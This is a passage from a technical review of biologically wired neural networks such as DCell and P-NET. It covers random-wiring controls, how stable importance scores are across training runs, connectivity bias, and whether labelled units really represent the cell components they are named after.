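The counts for DeepKEGG are hard to judge without a baseline. If a fifth of the features were tumour-related, 100 features picked at random would include about 20, so neither ranking would have done better than chance. The sets of 21 and 20 could also contain different genes. The correlations, too, need to be compared with the agreement between two training runs of the same network with the same wiring. If that agreement were about 0.4 for PASNet, changing the wiring would have had no effect on the ranking, whereas if it were 0.9, the effect would be large.

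All four comparisons concern input features. Both versions receive the same data, and a gene whose activity differs strongly between patients and healthy people is useful whichever hidden units it feeds, so it is not surprising that a random network finds it. But because a network with arbitrary groups of genes can also rank well-known disease genes at the top, the result weakens the common argument that such a ranking is a sign that a biologically wired network has learned the biology.

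These comparisons don't show whether a hidden unit represents its pathway. In the random version, a unit labelled "cell cycle" receives an arbitrary set of genes, so its label has no meaning. Caranzano and colleagues therefore left out PathCNN, whose explanations rank whole pathways. They suggest that units in the biological versions may respond to several unrelated signals at once, but they did not test this.

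Researchers could still use the random version to check rankings of units, by counting how often units with arbitrary genes score as highly as the top units of the real network. If this happened often, a high score for the "cell cycle" unit would be weak evidence that the cell cycle is involved in the disease.

### Controls for DCell, DrugCell and P-NET

Of these three models, only P-NET is among the 15, and its results with random wiring do not clearly show that its connections have to follow Reactome.

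DrugCell's own control supports the same conclusion, since shuffling the genes among the subsystems did not significantly reduce accuracy. But the test could easily have missed a small effect of the wiring, because DrugCell was trained on few cell lines and much of its overall correlation may come from differences between drugs.

The published claim for DCell is the opposite. A 2018 UC San Diego press release reports that Ideker and Ma deliberately gave the model false biology. When they wired ribosomes to apoptosis, in which cells kill themselves, DCell "could no longer predict cell growth". The press release doesn't give the accuracy of either version or state whether the team retrained the network after the change.

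The effect of rewiring depends greatly on whether the network is then retrained. Moving a group of connections after training sends values to units whose weights were not trained on them, so the predictions should get worse whether or not the new arrangement makes biological sense. A retrained network would be unlikely to fail completely, because a ribosome gene attached to the wrong subsystem still has a route to the root, and DCell has separate weights for every gene. It could therefore still learn how much each single deletion slows growth, which accounts for much of the variation in the data.

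The example also tests only one deliberately chosen error, whereas a random-wiring control needs many random arrangements because the accuracy of any one depends partly on luck. The drop in accuracy shows only that the altered network fits the measurements less well, not that the virtual cell "knows" the arrangement is impossible, as the press release says.

The ontotype provides stronger evidence that the hierarchy matters in yeast. When Yu and colleagues randomised GO, the correlation between the ontotype's predictions and measured genetic interactions fell from 0.35 to 0.04. Its random forest receives only the number of missing genes in each term and has no separate weight for each gene, so it can't easily recover the lost information when terms group unrelated genes. DCell can adjust its weights to compensate for a poor grouping, so the ontotype's result doesn't show how much DCell's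 predictions would worsen.

The phenotype may also explain part of the contrast with the human models. Genetic interactions are concentrated among genes that share a GO term, so knowing which genes belong together should help predict these interactions. A diagnosis, however, can often be made from a few strongly altered genes, each useful by itself. Caranzano and colleagues suspect that human gene regulation is too complex for current pathway databases, and propose repeating the comparison in simpler organisms such as bacteria.

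Yeast would be a good place to start. For a convincing control, researchers would swap DCell's connections in pairs, as in wiring X, so that every gene and subsystem keeps its number of connections. They would retrain the network on several such hierarchies and measure accuracy on genetic interactions, since the effects of single deletions could hide a difference in predicted growth. Using fewer units per subsystem would make it harder for the network to compensate for the wrong groups. Researchers could also use these networks to test DCell's laboratory comparisons, by measuring how well a unit labeled "unfolded protein response" but given the wrong genes matches the glow of the Hac1 reporter.

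## How stable the importance scores are

Researchers often train a visible neural network once and report the subsystems with the highest importance scores. A second run with the same data and wiring can reach the same accuracy but rank different subsystems highest. Other scores hardly change between runs, but only because they depend more on the wiring than on the data.

### Splitting the credit between two subsystems

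Suppose a gene belongs to two subsystems, A and B, and deleting it lowers growth from 1 to 0.6. In a simple network, the predicted growth without the gene is 1 − a − b, where a is the growth lost through A and b the growth lost through B. Any a and b that add up to 0.4 fit the measurement. The network could assign all 0.4 to A, or 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B, and predict growth correctly either way.

The random starting values of a and b determine the split between them. Raising a has the same effect on the error as raising b, so back-propagation changes both by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them stays the same as it was at the start.

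| | a at the start | b at the start | a after training | b after training | Predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Run 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A ranks first in run 1 and B in run 2. Measuring the same strain again would not settle which is more important. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) similarly argues that when candidate causes always change together, the quantity to be estimated is undefined, however much data one collects.

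Deleting a second gene that belongs only to A can help. Suppose this lowers growth by 0.3. If losing any of its genes disables A completely, a must be 0.3 and b must be 0.1. Otherwise, the second deletion is less informative, because DCell has a separate weight for each gene. The new strain shows how much the second gene matters through A, but the first gene could have a different effect through A. The ontotype avoids this problem because it counts all genes in a term equally.

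DCell's extra readouts probably make its RLIPP scores vary less between runs. If two subsystems, A and B, share a gene, the readouts push both to respond to that gene in every run. But B can then score as important even if the gene affects growth only through A.

This kind of ambiguity can arise even with noiseless data and correct wiring. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a preprint, describes a test in which a "student" network learned from noiseless data generated by a "teacher" network with identical wiring. The student reproduced the teacher's outputs perfectly but failed to recover the teacher's gene-to-pathway weights or the values of its pathway units. Such a mismatch doesn't affect a ranking by absolute score if it only reverses a unit's sign, but it does if it splits the credit differently among units.

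### Scores that come from the wiring

A unit can also score highly because many paths pass through it. *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data* uses a score that shows how this happens. To score an input, one multiplies the absolute weights along each of its paths to the output, adds up the products, and divides by the total for all inputs. To score a hidden unit, one multiplies the score of each input that reaches it by the weights on the way to the unit, adds up the results, and divides by the total for the layer.

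Suppose one pathway has two genes and another has eight. Every gene has a weight of 0.1 to its pathway, and both pathways have a weight of 0.5 to the output. All ten genes have the same score, 0.1. The small pathway gets 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the large one gets 8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 20% and 80% of the total. The large pathway can rank first even before training, because random weights of similar size would give roughly the same result.

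This bias is easy to miss because well-studied genes tend to have more recorded connections. Inflated scores are therefore more common for genes and pathways that readers already expect to find. Wysocka and colleagues describe how researchers can check results against existing knowledge and reject or flag those that don't match, but many inflated scores would pass this check.

### Knowledge-primed neural networks

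*Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020) addressed both problems. In its networks, each hidden unit stands for a protein, or occasionally a complex or family of proteins, instead of a broad process. Each connection stands for a regulatory relation recorded in a database, such as one protein activating another.

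A receptor on a cell's surface passes a signal through a series of proteins to transcription factors, which change gene activity. The network runs in the opposite direction. Its input is measured gene activity, its hidden units stand for transcription factors and signalling proteins, and its output stands for the receptor and predicts whether it has received a signal.

To score a hidden unit, the program makes one prediction with the unit's value raised by 0.001 and another with it lowered by 0.001, then divides the difference by 0.002. If the predicted probabilities are 0.7002 and 0.6998, the score is 0.0004 / 0.002 = 0.2. Fortelny and Bock use the absolute value because a unit's sign is arbitrary.

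They tested their remedies on small networks with 2,000 simulated cells. In half the cells, they doubled or halved the activity of chosen genes, so they knew which hidden units should score highly. They trained each network 90 times.

In the first simulation, two hidden units carried the same information. Their scores had a correlation of −0.79 across the runs, so when one scored high, the other tended to score low, as A and B do in the table above. The remedy was dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. With 30% of hidden units dropped, the correlation rose to 0.99.

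The credit-splitting example shows why dropout has this effect. If A accounts for the whole 0.4, dropping A causes a squared error of 0.16 and dropping B causes none. If A and B account for 0.2 each, dropping either one causes a squared error of 0.04. The errors total 0.16 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so training favours an even split. This makes the scores repeatable, but the even split comes from the training method. If a real cell loses growth only through A, dropout will still tend to give B half the credit in every run.

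The second simulation had three hidden units with several informative genes each and three with only one. Ordinary training gave both groups similar scores, presumably because one informative gene was enough for an accurate prediction. Fortelny and Bock then applied dropout to the input genes as well, and the scores separated the two groups. With 30% dropout, a unit with one informative gene loses its signal 30% of the time, while a unit with three informative genes loses all three less than 3% of the time.

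To correct for connectivity bias, Fortelny and Bock used control inputs, artificial data in which every gene predicts the output equally well, so any difference between scores must come from the network. They simulated a network with two upper units, A and B, where A was connected to two lower units and B to eight. B scored higher on the control inputs. They then made both of A's lower units informative but only a minority of B's. Subtracting the control scores from the scores on these data showed that A mattered more than its connections alone would explain.

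### The T-cell receptor test

The main test with real data used 1,735 cells from a human T-cell line. Researchers had stimulated the T-cell receptor, which detects foreign material, in only some of the cells. Fortelny and Bock again trained the network 90 times at each level of dropout.

| | No dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of scores between two runs | 0.737 | 0.912 |
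| Middle half of the correlations | 0.608 to 0.854 | 0.814 to 0.961 |
| Median AUC | 0.984 | 0.982 |

Dropout therefore made the scores much more consistent, with almost no loss of accuracy. These correlations are between the scores of all the units in one run and the scores of the same units in another, whereas the −0.79 in the simulation was between the scores of two units across runs.

After correction with control inputs, the high-scoring units included NF-κB, a transcription factor complex, and MAPK14, a signalling enzyme, both known to act in T-cell signalling. Few of the high-scoring regulators had changed much in gene activity, so methods that rank the input genes did not find them. Fortelny and Bock compared the ranking with published knowledge but did not measure the proteins' activity in these cells, which they suggest for future work.

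The ranking can match published knowledge even without informative data. When Fortelny and Bock shuffled the connections and left out the correction, the known T-cell regulators were about as concentrated among the high scorers as in the real network. The same was true of networks trained only on control inputs. After the correction, the real network had one of the strongest concentrations. A list of familiar regulators is therefore weak evidence unless the scores have been corrected for the effect of the wiring.

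The correction can also hide important proteins. ZAP70, an enzyme close to the receptor, is next to the output in the network and received the highest possible score with both real and control data. The difference was zero, so ZAP70 dropped out of the results. This kind of comparison cannot show whether a unit is important when the network's wiring gives it the top score regardless of the data.

The team ran t-tests on 42 trained networks per group to decide which differences were significant, and corrected for the number of units tested. Extra training runs make such a test more sensitive, but they add no new cells. A significant result therefore means the difference would probably recur if someone retrained the networks on the same data, but it doesn't show that the same protein would matter in another batch of cells.

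### Retraining P-NET

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) applied these methods to published models. They first reviewed 25 other models, including DCell, DrugCell and P-NET. They found that only one model's developers had trained it repeatedly, and only DTox's developers had compared its scores with those from shuffled labels.

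They then trained P-NET on an office laptop, once with the original random seeds and 50 times with new ones. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, and many scores stayed close to the published ones, but a considerable number did not. In each of the two broadest pathway layers, the highest-ranked unit in the original network came second in the replicates. This is a small change in rank, but a paper that named only the top pathway would have named a different one.

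DTox, which predicts whether a chemical is toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, where a value near −1 means that the order of scores in one run is almost exactly reversed in the other. If DTox's scores can be negative, some of these reversals could be due to arbitrary changes of sign, in which case the absolute values would agree better.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured connectivity bias in P-NET by training 51 networks on each of two kinds of control data. For the first, they marked every gene as mutated and amplified in advanced tumours and as normal in primary ones. For the second, they kept the real mutations but assigned the labels "primary" and "advanced" at random.

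| Control | AUC | Correlation of its scores with those from the real data |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene equally informative | close to 1 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled labels | close to 0.5 | 0.48 |

In both cases, some units scored consistently higher than others. The top units in the real data scored far above the first control, but many lower-ranked units scored at or below it. With shuffled labels, the control scores were about as large as the real ones, including those of some top units.

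The first control makes all genes identical, so only the wiring can produce differences in their scores. The second shuffles the labels but keeps each gene's mutation rate, and frequently mutated genes give the network more opportunity to fit chance patterns. This may be one reason the shuffled scores resemble the real ones more closely. The paper describes a single random labelling. If all 51 networks shared it, some of their agreement could come from chance patterns in those labels. A new shuffle for each run would avoid this.

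P-NET already corrected for highly connected units using their number of direct connections, but the bias remained. The scores correlated more strongly with reachability, the number of units whose values can reach a given unit by any path. For example, a pathway with two children of 100 genes each has two direct inputs but can receive input from up to 200 genes, while one with ten children of five genes each has ten direct inputs but can receive input from at most 50 genes.

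### What the corrected scores mean

For the final ranking, Esser-Skala and Fortelny averaged the scores over all runs and subtracted the average scores obtained with shuffled labels. The corrected scores were positive for AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, and for MDM4, which the P-NET team had tested in the laboratory. TP53 had a negative corrected score, although mutations in it are known to drive prostate cancer.

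A negative score doesn't mean that a gene is unimportant. Before subtracting one set of scores from the other, the team applied quantile normalisation, which replaces the scores so that both sets have the same highest value, second-highest value and so on.

| Unit | Real score | Control score | Real, normalised | Control, normalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
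| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 2 scores higher with real data than with control data, but its corrected score is negative because it ranks lower with real data. The differences always add up to zero across the units normalised together, so if some are positive, others must be negative.

To test whether the correction makes scores more specific, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to recognise metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with 717 to 1,668 samples of each. The raw scores were similar across cancers, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

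Much of the original similarity therefore came from something the shuffled networks shared. But the drop alone doesn't prove that the corrected scores are more accurate. Subtracting one noisy score from another adds noise, which also lowers correlations, and the correction may remove biology that the four cancers have in common. To check whether the corrected scores are specific to a cancer, one could split the patients with that cancer into two groups and correct each group's scores separately. If they are specific, the two groups' scores should be much more similar to each other than to those of other cancers.

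Nordenstorm and colleagues tested connections instead of units. They added 100 random connections to a model of cell signalling and trained 50 such models at each of three strengths of the penalty on large weights, for each of three datasets. When the penalty was strong enough, training weakened the random connections more than those from the database. They say a model must pass this test to be trusted, but that passing isn't enough. The test can expose a network that relies on false connections, but it doesn't determine how much importance to assign to each of two real ones.

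### Before naming an important subsystem

A careful user could combine these checks in the following order.

1. Before training, compare the samples in which each subsystem has altered genes. If two subsystems have identical patterns of altered genes across all samples, the data can't separate them, and any result should name both.

2. Train the network at least 50 times with different random seeds and keep the runs that predict about equally well. The seeds should also change which units dropout removes, since *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* treats dropout as a source of variation alongside the starting weights. Report the spread of each subsystem's rank as well as its average. A subsystem with an average rank of 10 may come tenth in every run, or first in half of them and nineteenth in the rest.

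3. Change the split of the data and any settings that had no strong justification, then compare the lists of top subsystems. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) does this for pathways in breast cancer with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both. Two lists of ten that share six have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. In that study, one model relied on much the same pathways under different settings and another did not.

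4. Train control networks on shuffled labels, with a new shuffle each time, and on equally informative inputs. Count how often each subsystem scores as high in the controls as in the real data. With 50 control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. In a network with DCell's 2,526 subsystems, about 50 would reach it by chance, so the user needs either far more control runs or a short list of candidates chosen in advance.

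5. For each remaining candidate, find the subsystems that share many of its genes, and alter a gene that belongs to only one of them. In yeast, a suitable deletion strain may already exist, while in human cells the experiment may require CRISPR. Record the network's prediction before measuring the result, and repeat the experiment with several genes from the same subsystem, because a single gene may affect the phenotype by a route that the hierarchy doesn't contain.

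## Whether a labelled unit computes what its label says

A subsystem's units can compute something other than what its label describes, even when the subsystem ranks near the top in every training run and scores far above its controls. A ranking measures only how much a unit contributes to the prediction. Testing whether the unit computes what its label says requires first deciding what the label means.

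### Three readings of one label

Someone who attaches the label "unfolded protein response" to a group of units may be making any of three claims:

- The input claim: the units receive information only from genes that belong to the unfolded protein response.
- The tracking claim: their state follows the activity of the response in a living cell.
- The effect claim: changing their state alters the predicted growth in the way that changing the response would alter the cell's growth.

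In DCell, the wiring guarantees that a unit receives input only from the genes and subsystems listed under it. This guarantee fails in G2PT, where information also flows down the hierarchy, and in Deep GONet, which keeps unlisted connections. Even strict wiring restricts only the values that reach a unit when the trained network runs. Training sets the weights by back-propagation through the whole hierarchy, so the units' response to the loss of the gene IRE1 also depends on how much of the damage other subsystems have learned to account for.

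The input claim also covers less than many labels suggest. Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, sort biological knowledge into six levels of detail, from plain gene sets to models with reaction rates. They decline to call a gene set a pathway, but most networks wired with Reactome keep only the gene set from each pathway. In such a network, the wiring behind a unit labelled "Signaling by EGFR" specifies which genes belong to the pathway but not how the signalling works.

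Ma and colleagues make the tracking claim when they write that genotypes "induce patterns of subsystem activities" in DCell. Testing this claim requires a measurable definition of activity. The Hac1 reporter provides one for the unfolded protein response. For a broader term such as DNA repair, the claim remains vague until someone chooses a measurement.

To test a unit's label, researchers need many strains, including some in which the strain's growth and the component's activity move in opposite directions. They also need an untrained network with the same wiring for comparison, because even random weights pass on information about altered genes in scrambled form. Kuenzi and colleagues trained a random forest to predict protein signals from DrugCell's states, but a forest might recover some of that information from an untrained network too. The forest's success is evidence about what DrugCell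 learned only if a forest does worse with the untrained network's states.

To test whether a unit has the same effect in the network as the corresponding component has in the cell, researchers need to make matching changes to both. Fortelny and Bock's importance score measures how much the network's output changes when a unit's value is changed slightly. CRISPR experiments change the cell, but the match is less exact because they disable genes that may act through several subsystems.

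The tracking claim can be true of a network when the effect claim is false. Suppose a unit follows the unfolded protein response perfectly, but its parents give it a weight of zero because another subsystem already supplies the same information. Conversely, units that tracked only the harm to growth could have the right effect on the prediction, but they wouldn't follow a response that rises in some sick strains and falls in others.

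### How a subsystem can pass its genes upward

The input claim doesn't imply the tracking claim either, because a subsystem can hand its whole input to its parent and leave the computation to be done there. Take a complex of ten genes that stops working when any one of them is missing. DCell's sizing rule gives it 20 units. The label would fit well if those units computed whether the complex works. But training could instead assign ten of the units to one gene each and leave the other ten idle:

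unit k = tanh(1 − 2xₖ)

Here xₖ is 1 if gene k is missing and 0 if it is present. Each unit has the value 0.76 when its gene is present and −0.76 when it is missing. Batch normalisation would rescale these values but keep them distinct. The state now records which genes are present, so all 1,024 combinations produce different states, but no unit indicates whether the complex works.

The parent can work that out. The ten values add up to about 7.6 in an unaltered cell, to 6.1 when one gene is missing, and to less when more are missing. Suppose a unit in the parent computes

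tanh(5 × (sum − 6.84))

This unit has the parent's label but follows the activity of the complex, with a value close to 1 when the complex works and close to −1 when it doesn't. A network that does the calculation in the complex's own units can make exactly the same predictions, so accuracy can't distinguish the two networks. RLIPP would attribute any improvement from the calculation to the parent.

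DCell's extra readouts do little to ensure that a unit computes what its label says. If a complex's units merely copy the states of its ten genes, a readout, which is a weighted sum, can still give each gene its own effect on growth and predict single losses well. When two of the genes are missing, it counts the damage twice. But if the training data contained every pair of 5,000 genes, 49,900 strains would lack exactly one of the ten genes and only 45 would lack two. Those 45 are less than 0.1% of the strains in which the complex is damaged, so errors on them put little pressure on training to move the calculation into the complex's own units. The penalty on large weights might favour one arrangement over the other, but it need not favour the one that fits the label.

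Spare units make copying easy, but labels can fail without them, as in the student–teacher test from the discussion of unstable scores.

Researchers could check for copying without laboratory experiments. If a unit's state describes only whether the complex works, strains that each lack a different essential member of the complex should all have nearly the same state, but if it copies the gene list, the state will differ from strain to strain. Such differences would show that the state contains more than the label describes, but not that the parent unit uses the extra information.

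### Several signals in the same units

One unit per gene is impossible in a subsystem with 200 genes, to which DCell gives 60 units. A network can still pass on most of the information through superposition, in which several signals share the same units. Each signal has its own pattern of values across the units, and each unit takes part in several patterns. Three signals, for example, can share two units:

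| Missing gene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for the loss of A, the next layer multiplies the two values by A's pattern, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero. The result is 1 if A is missing and 0 if B or C is. The same method works for B and C. If A and B are both missing and their patterns add up, the units' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The signals now interfere, but one can still tell which genes are missing.

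Superposition works best when few signals occur at once. Yeast deletion data suit it well because a strain lacks at most two genes out of thousands. A tumour with dozens of mutations would cause more interference.

Unit 1 in the table has no simple meaning of its own. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, describes this as usual, noting that artificial neurons tend to be polysemantic, responding to confusing mixtures of features or to nothing a person could name. Strict wiring limits the mixture to the subsystem's own genes, which narrows it substantially for a complex of six genes but only weakly for a term like "DNA repair". P-NET has one unit per pathway, so all the signals that a pathway passes on share a single value. In DCell, the difficulty arises when researchers reduce a subsystem's state to its principal components. The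 direction in which strains differ most may reflect which gene is missing rather than how active the subsystem is.

A similar problem, called leakage, affects concept bottleneck models, which *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) includes among the basic techniques of interpretable machine learning. Such a model first estimates named concepts, such as "hooked beak" and "white head" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Suppose eagles and falcons both have hooked beaks, and the model gives the concept a value of 0.90 for eagles and 0.98 for falcons. Both values mean "yes", but the final layer can separate the two birds by checking whether the value is above 0.94. The value therefore also contains information about the species that isn't part of the named concept.

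The training data for concept bottleneck models usually record which concepts are present in each example. DCell's training data contain no measured subsystem activities, so its training does even less to make a unit's state represent the subsystem named in its label.

One defence against leakage is to round every concept to yes or no. Rounding DCell's units one by one wouldn't stop copying, since the copying units in the example already have only two values. Researchers would have to reduce each subsystem's whole state to a single value, "normal" or "disrupted", then retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. The loss would overstate the leakage, because a real subsystem can be partly active and rounding removes that information too.

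### Do parts of the network represent parts of the cell?

Yu and colleagues made the general case for built-in structure in 2018. The Ideker Lab says that people can inspect visible neural networks to find the molecular events responsible for each prediction. Wysocka and colleagues see the main benefit as decomposability, meaning that a specialist can follow data through the model and match its parts to biological mechanisms. *Beyond the black box with biologically informed neural networks* (Selby, Sprang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as improving both prediction and explainability.

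A unit's built-in label rules out many interpretations of the unit, since one that receives no information about ribosome genes can't represent the condition of the ribosome. Experimenters can also use the label to decide what to measure before anyone has looked at the trained weights. But inspecting a unit reveals an event in the cell only if the unit's activity tracks the state of the component it is named after.

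*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes "interpretability", how well people can understand a model's inner workings, from "explainability", how well they can map the model onto knowledge of the field. DCell has a map from units to cell components before training starts, but the calculation inside each group of units still needs to be worked out.

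Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, questions whether such maps are justified for neural networks in general. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of hidden values represents something if it does a job inside the network, and trained networks clearly have such patterns. In the relational sense, part of a model represents part of the world by corresponding to it. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent in this second sense, because people assign them to measured quantities, but he doubts that the parts between them do.

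Duede compares two kinds of model. In a linear regression, nearly every variable stands for something that someone observed. A lattice gas simulates a fluid with points that move on a grid in discrete steps. It can reproduce large-scale flow, but anyone who took the grid for a feature of real fluids would draw false conclusions. Duede argues that researchers have no good reason to think neural networks are more like the regression than the lattice gas, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the networks' parts represent nothing.

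Duede criticizes a materials-science study in which researchers trained a network to predict the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms. The network's early layers grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and its later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. The researchers concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede replies that this interpretation assumes the layers contain such knowledge, which the study needed to establish. Each layer applies a mathematical function to the previous layer's output, but these successive functions need not correspond to increasingly complex concepts.

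Duede also considers the idea that the content is spread over the whole network. If so, changing one weight or retraining the network changes what every unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect any one unit to have a stable meaning.

These arguments concern fully connected networks, and strict wiring weakens both. DCell's designers arranged its layers to correspond to levels of organisation, and changing one unit's weights can't alter the states of subsystems below it. Within a group, however, every unit receives all of the group's inputs, so Duede's argument still applies on a smaller scale. He asks for evidence that doesn't already assume that parts of the network correspond to parts of the world. The fluorescence measurements provide this kind of evidence for the unfolded protein response, but there is no such evidence for most of DCell's subsystems.

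Kieval gives more weight to design. He says that users of an ordinary network read off its prediction without interpreting its parts, whereas scientists usually reason from parts of a model to parts of the world. He argues that a design based on sound theory can partly fill this gap by making the network more likely to learn real structure. For example, the design of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, draws on the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points can't exceed the distance through a third. Kieval calls the resulting support "defeasible warrant", a reason for confidence that further evidence can overturn. Even then, he says, the precise content of the network's internal representations remains inaccessible.

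DCell's hierarchy seems to qualify as a theory-based constraint, although Kieval doesn't discuss it. But GO's annotations have gaps and errors, so they are a less secure constraint than the triangle inequality, which holds for all distances in space. The random-wiring results also weaken Kieval's warrant for DCell, because they suggest that a network can predict well without real biology in its wiring. And the warrant supports confidence in the model as a whole rather than in the label on one group of units.

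Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. This fits DCell well, because we could know exactly how its DNA repair units calculate their outputs and still not know whether yeast repairs its DNA in a corresponding way.

Warrell, Ganca and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability and implicit model semantics in biomedicine and deep learning*, approach the problem through model semantics, a term from the philosophy of science for how models relate to real phenomena. According to Liora's short news summary, *Formal framework reshapes biomedical deep learning model semantics*, the framework divides interpretability into formally defined components and treats existing methods for interpreting networks as only one part of a model's semantics. It is meant to analyse those methods rather than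 add another. For a visible neural network, this analysis could specify whether a label refers to a list of genes, a measurable activity or an effect on growth, but it would still take an experiment to decide whether the label is correct.

### Swapping states between strains

Interpretability researchers test what part of a network does by transferring its values from one input to another, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, classes it among the techniques for finding out which mechanisms a network relies on, as opposed to what information its units contain. For DCell, the test would have four steps:

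1. Run the network on strain s and save the state of one subsystem.
2. Run it on strain b, but replace that subsystem's state with the saved one.
3. Continue the calculation up to the root and record the predicted growth.
4. Compare the result with the growth of strain b when the real subsystem is as active as it is in strain s.

Written as a condition, the effect claim requires:

predicted growth (b, with the state from s) ≈ measured growth (b, with the activity from s)

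A computer can calculate the left side in seconds, but finding the right side requires an experiment that changes the activity of one subsystem without changing the rest of the cell.

In a strictly wired network, some swaps give no new information. In the toy network from the chapter on wiring, subsystem 1 has the state −0.76 when gene A is missing. Inserting this state into a strain without D gives a predicted growth of 0.62. Deleting both A and D at the input gives the same prediction, because A affects the root only through subsystem 1. A swap becomes informative when a gene has several routes to the root, as A would if it also belonged to subsystem 2, with a weight of −1 there.

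| Simulation | State of subsystem 1 | State of subsystem 2 | Predicted growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cell | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Gene A missing | −0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Unaltered cell with subsystem 1 from the strain without A | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Unaltered cell with subsystem 2 from the strain without A | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Damage to subsystem 1 alone lowers predicted growth by 0.25, and damage to subsystem 2 alone lowers it by 0.05. Damage to both lowers it by 0.61, so about half of the loss comes from their interaction at the root. Researchers could check this in yeast with separation-of-function mutations, which disable one role of a gene's protein and leave another intact. If the mutation that affects only subsystem 1 reduced growth by far more or less than 0.25, the network's estimate of that subsystem's effect would be wrong, even if its prediction for the full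 deletion of A were correct.

The strain without PMT1 and IRE1 would suit such a test in DCell. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor growth to the failed unfolded protein response, but 243 subsystems contain at least one of the two genes. One could simulate the double mutant, insert the unfolded protein response state of an unaltered cell, and let the other subsystems respond as before. If the predicted growth barely rose, the prediction would depend mainly on other routes, and the explanation would be wrong about how the network makes its prediction. If it rose from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, the HAC1 experiment suggested earlier could test the same effect in the laboratory. A similar recovery there would support the effect claim, while no recovery would suggest that DCell had predicted the poor growth for the wrong reason.

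The inserted state can create a combination that never occurred in training, such as a healthy unfolded protein response alongside disrupted subsystems that share its genes, and the network may respond erratically. Repeating the swap with several of the other 242 subsystems, and with states from different healthy-looking strains, would show whether the recovery is specific to the unfolded protein response.

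Researchers could also use the existing fluorescence data to find two strains that lack different genes of the response but glow equally brightly, then swap the unit's states between them in DCell. If the rest of DCell uses the state only as a measure of activity, the predictions should hardly change. A large change would mean that the state also carries information about which gene is missing, or some other detail that brightness doesn't capture.

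The checks that Ma and colleagues published did not include a state swap, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run one on DCell or a similar network. Conan applied interpretability tools to a different kind of biomedical network, one that helps estimate the effects of treatments. He reports that such tools can be used to check what these networks represent and to find the separate routes by which they process different types of input.

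Kieval objects that activation patching explains the model without necessarily explaining the world. The objection is fair when the swap is done only on a computer, so the right side of the condition has to come from a cell.

### Names found after training

Researchers can also train a network without biological wiring and then search it for recognisable features, rather than naming its units in advance. This search assumes that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and argue that we can define how faithfully an explanation fits a model. Their position is more optimistic than Duede's, but the two are partly compatible, because an explanation can describe a network faithfully even when the network models the cell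 incorrectly.

The yeast autoencoder of 2016 matched single hidden units with transcription factors. Superposition makes that difficult in many networks, so researchers now often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's hidden values. It has many more features than the first network has units, but a penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one input. If h is the list of hidden values, f the list of features and ĥ the reconstruction of h from f, the loss is:

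L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. In the example with three signals in two units, a successful sparse autoencoder would have one feature for each missing gene. A person or a program then compares the inputs that activate each feature with a catalogue of known biology.

A feature named in this way has passed a test that DCell's units never had to pass, and the search can also find features that no database contains. But the input claim is no longer guaranteed, because a feature that matches the ribosome may also respond to genes unrelated to it. Comparing thousands of features with thousands of terms will also produce some matches by chance. A feature can correlate with a process in the data without affecting the prediction, so testing the effect claim still requires the same interventions.

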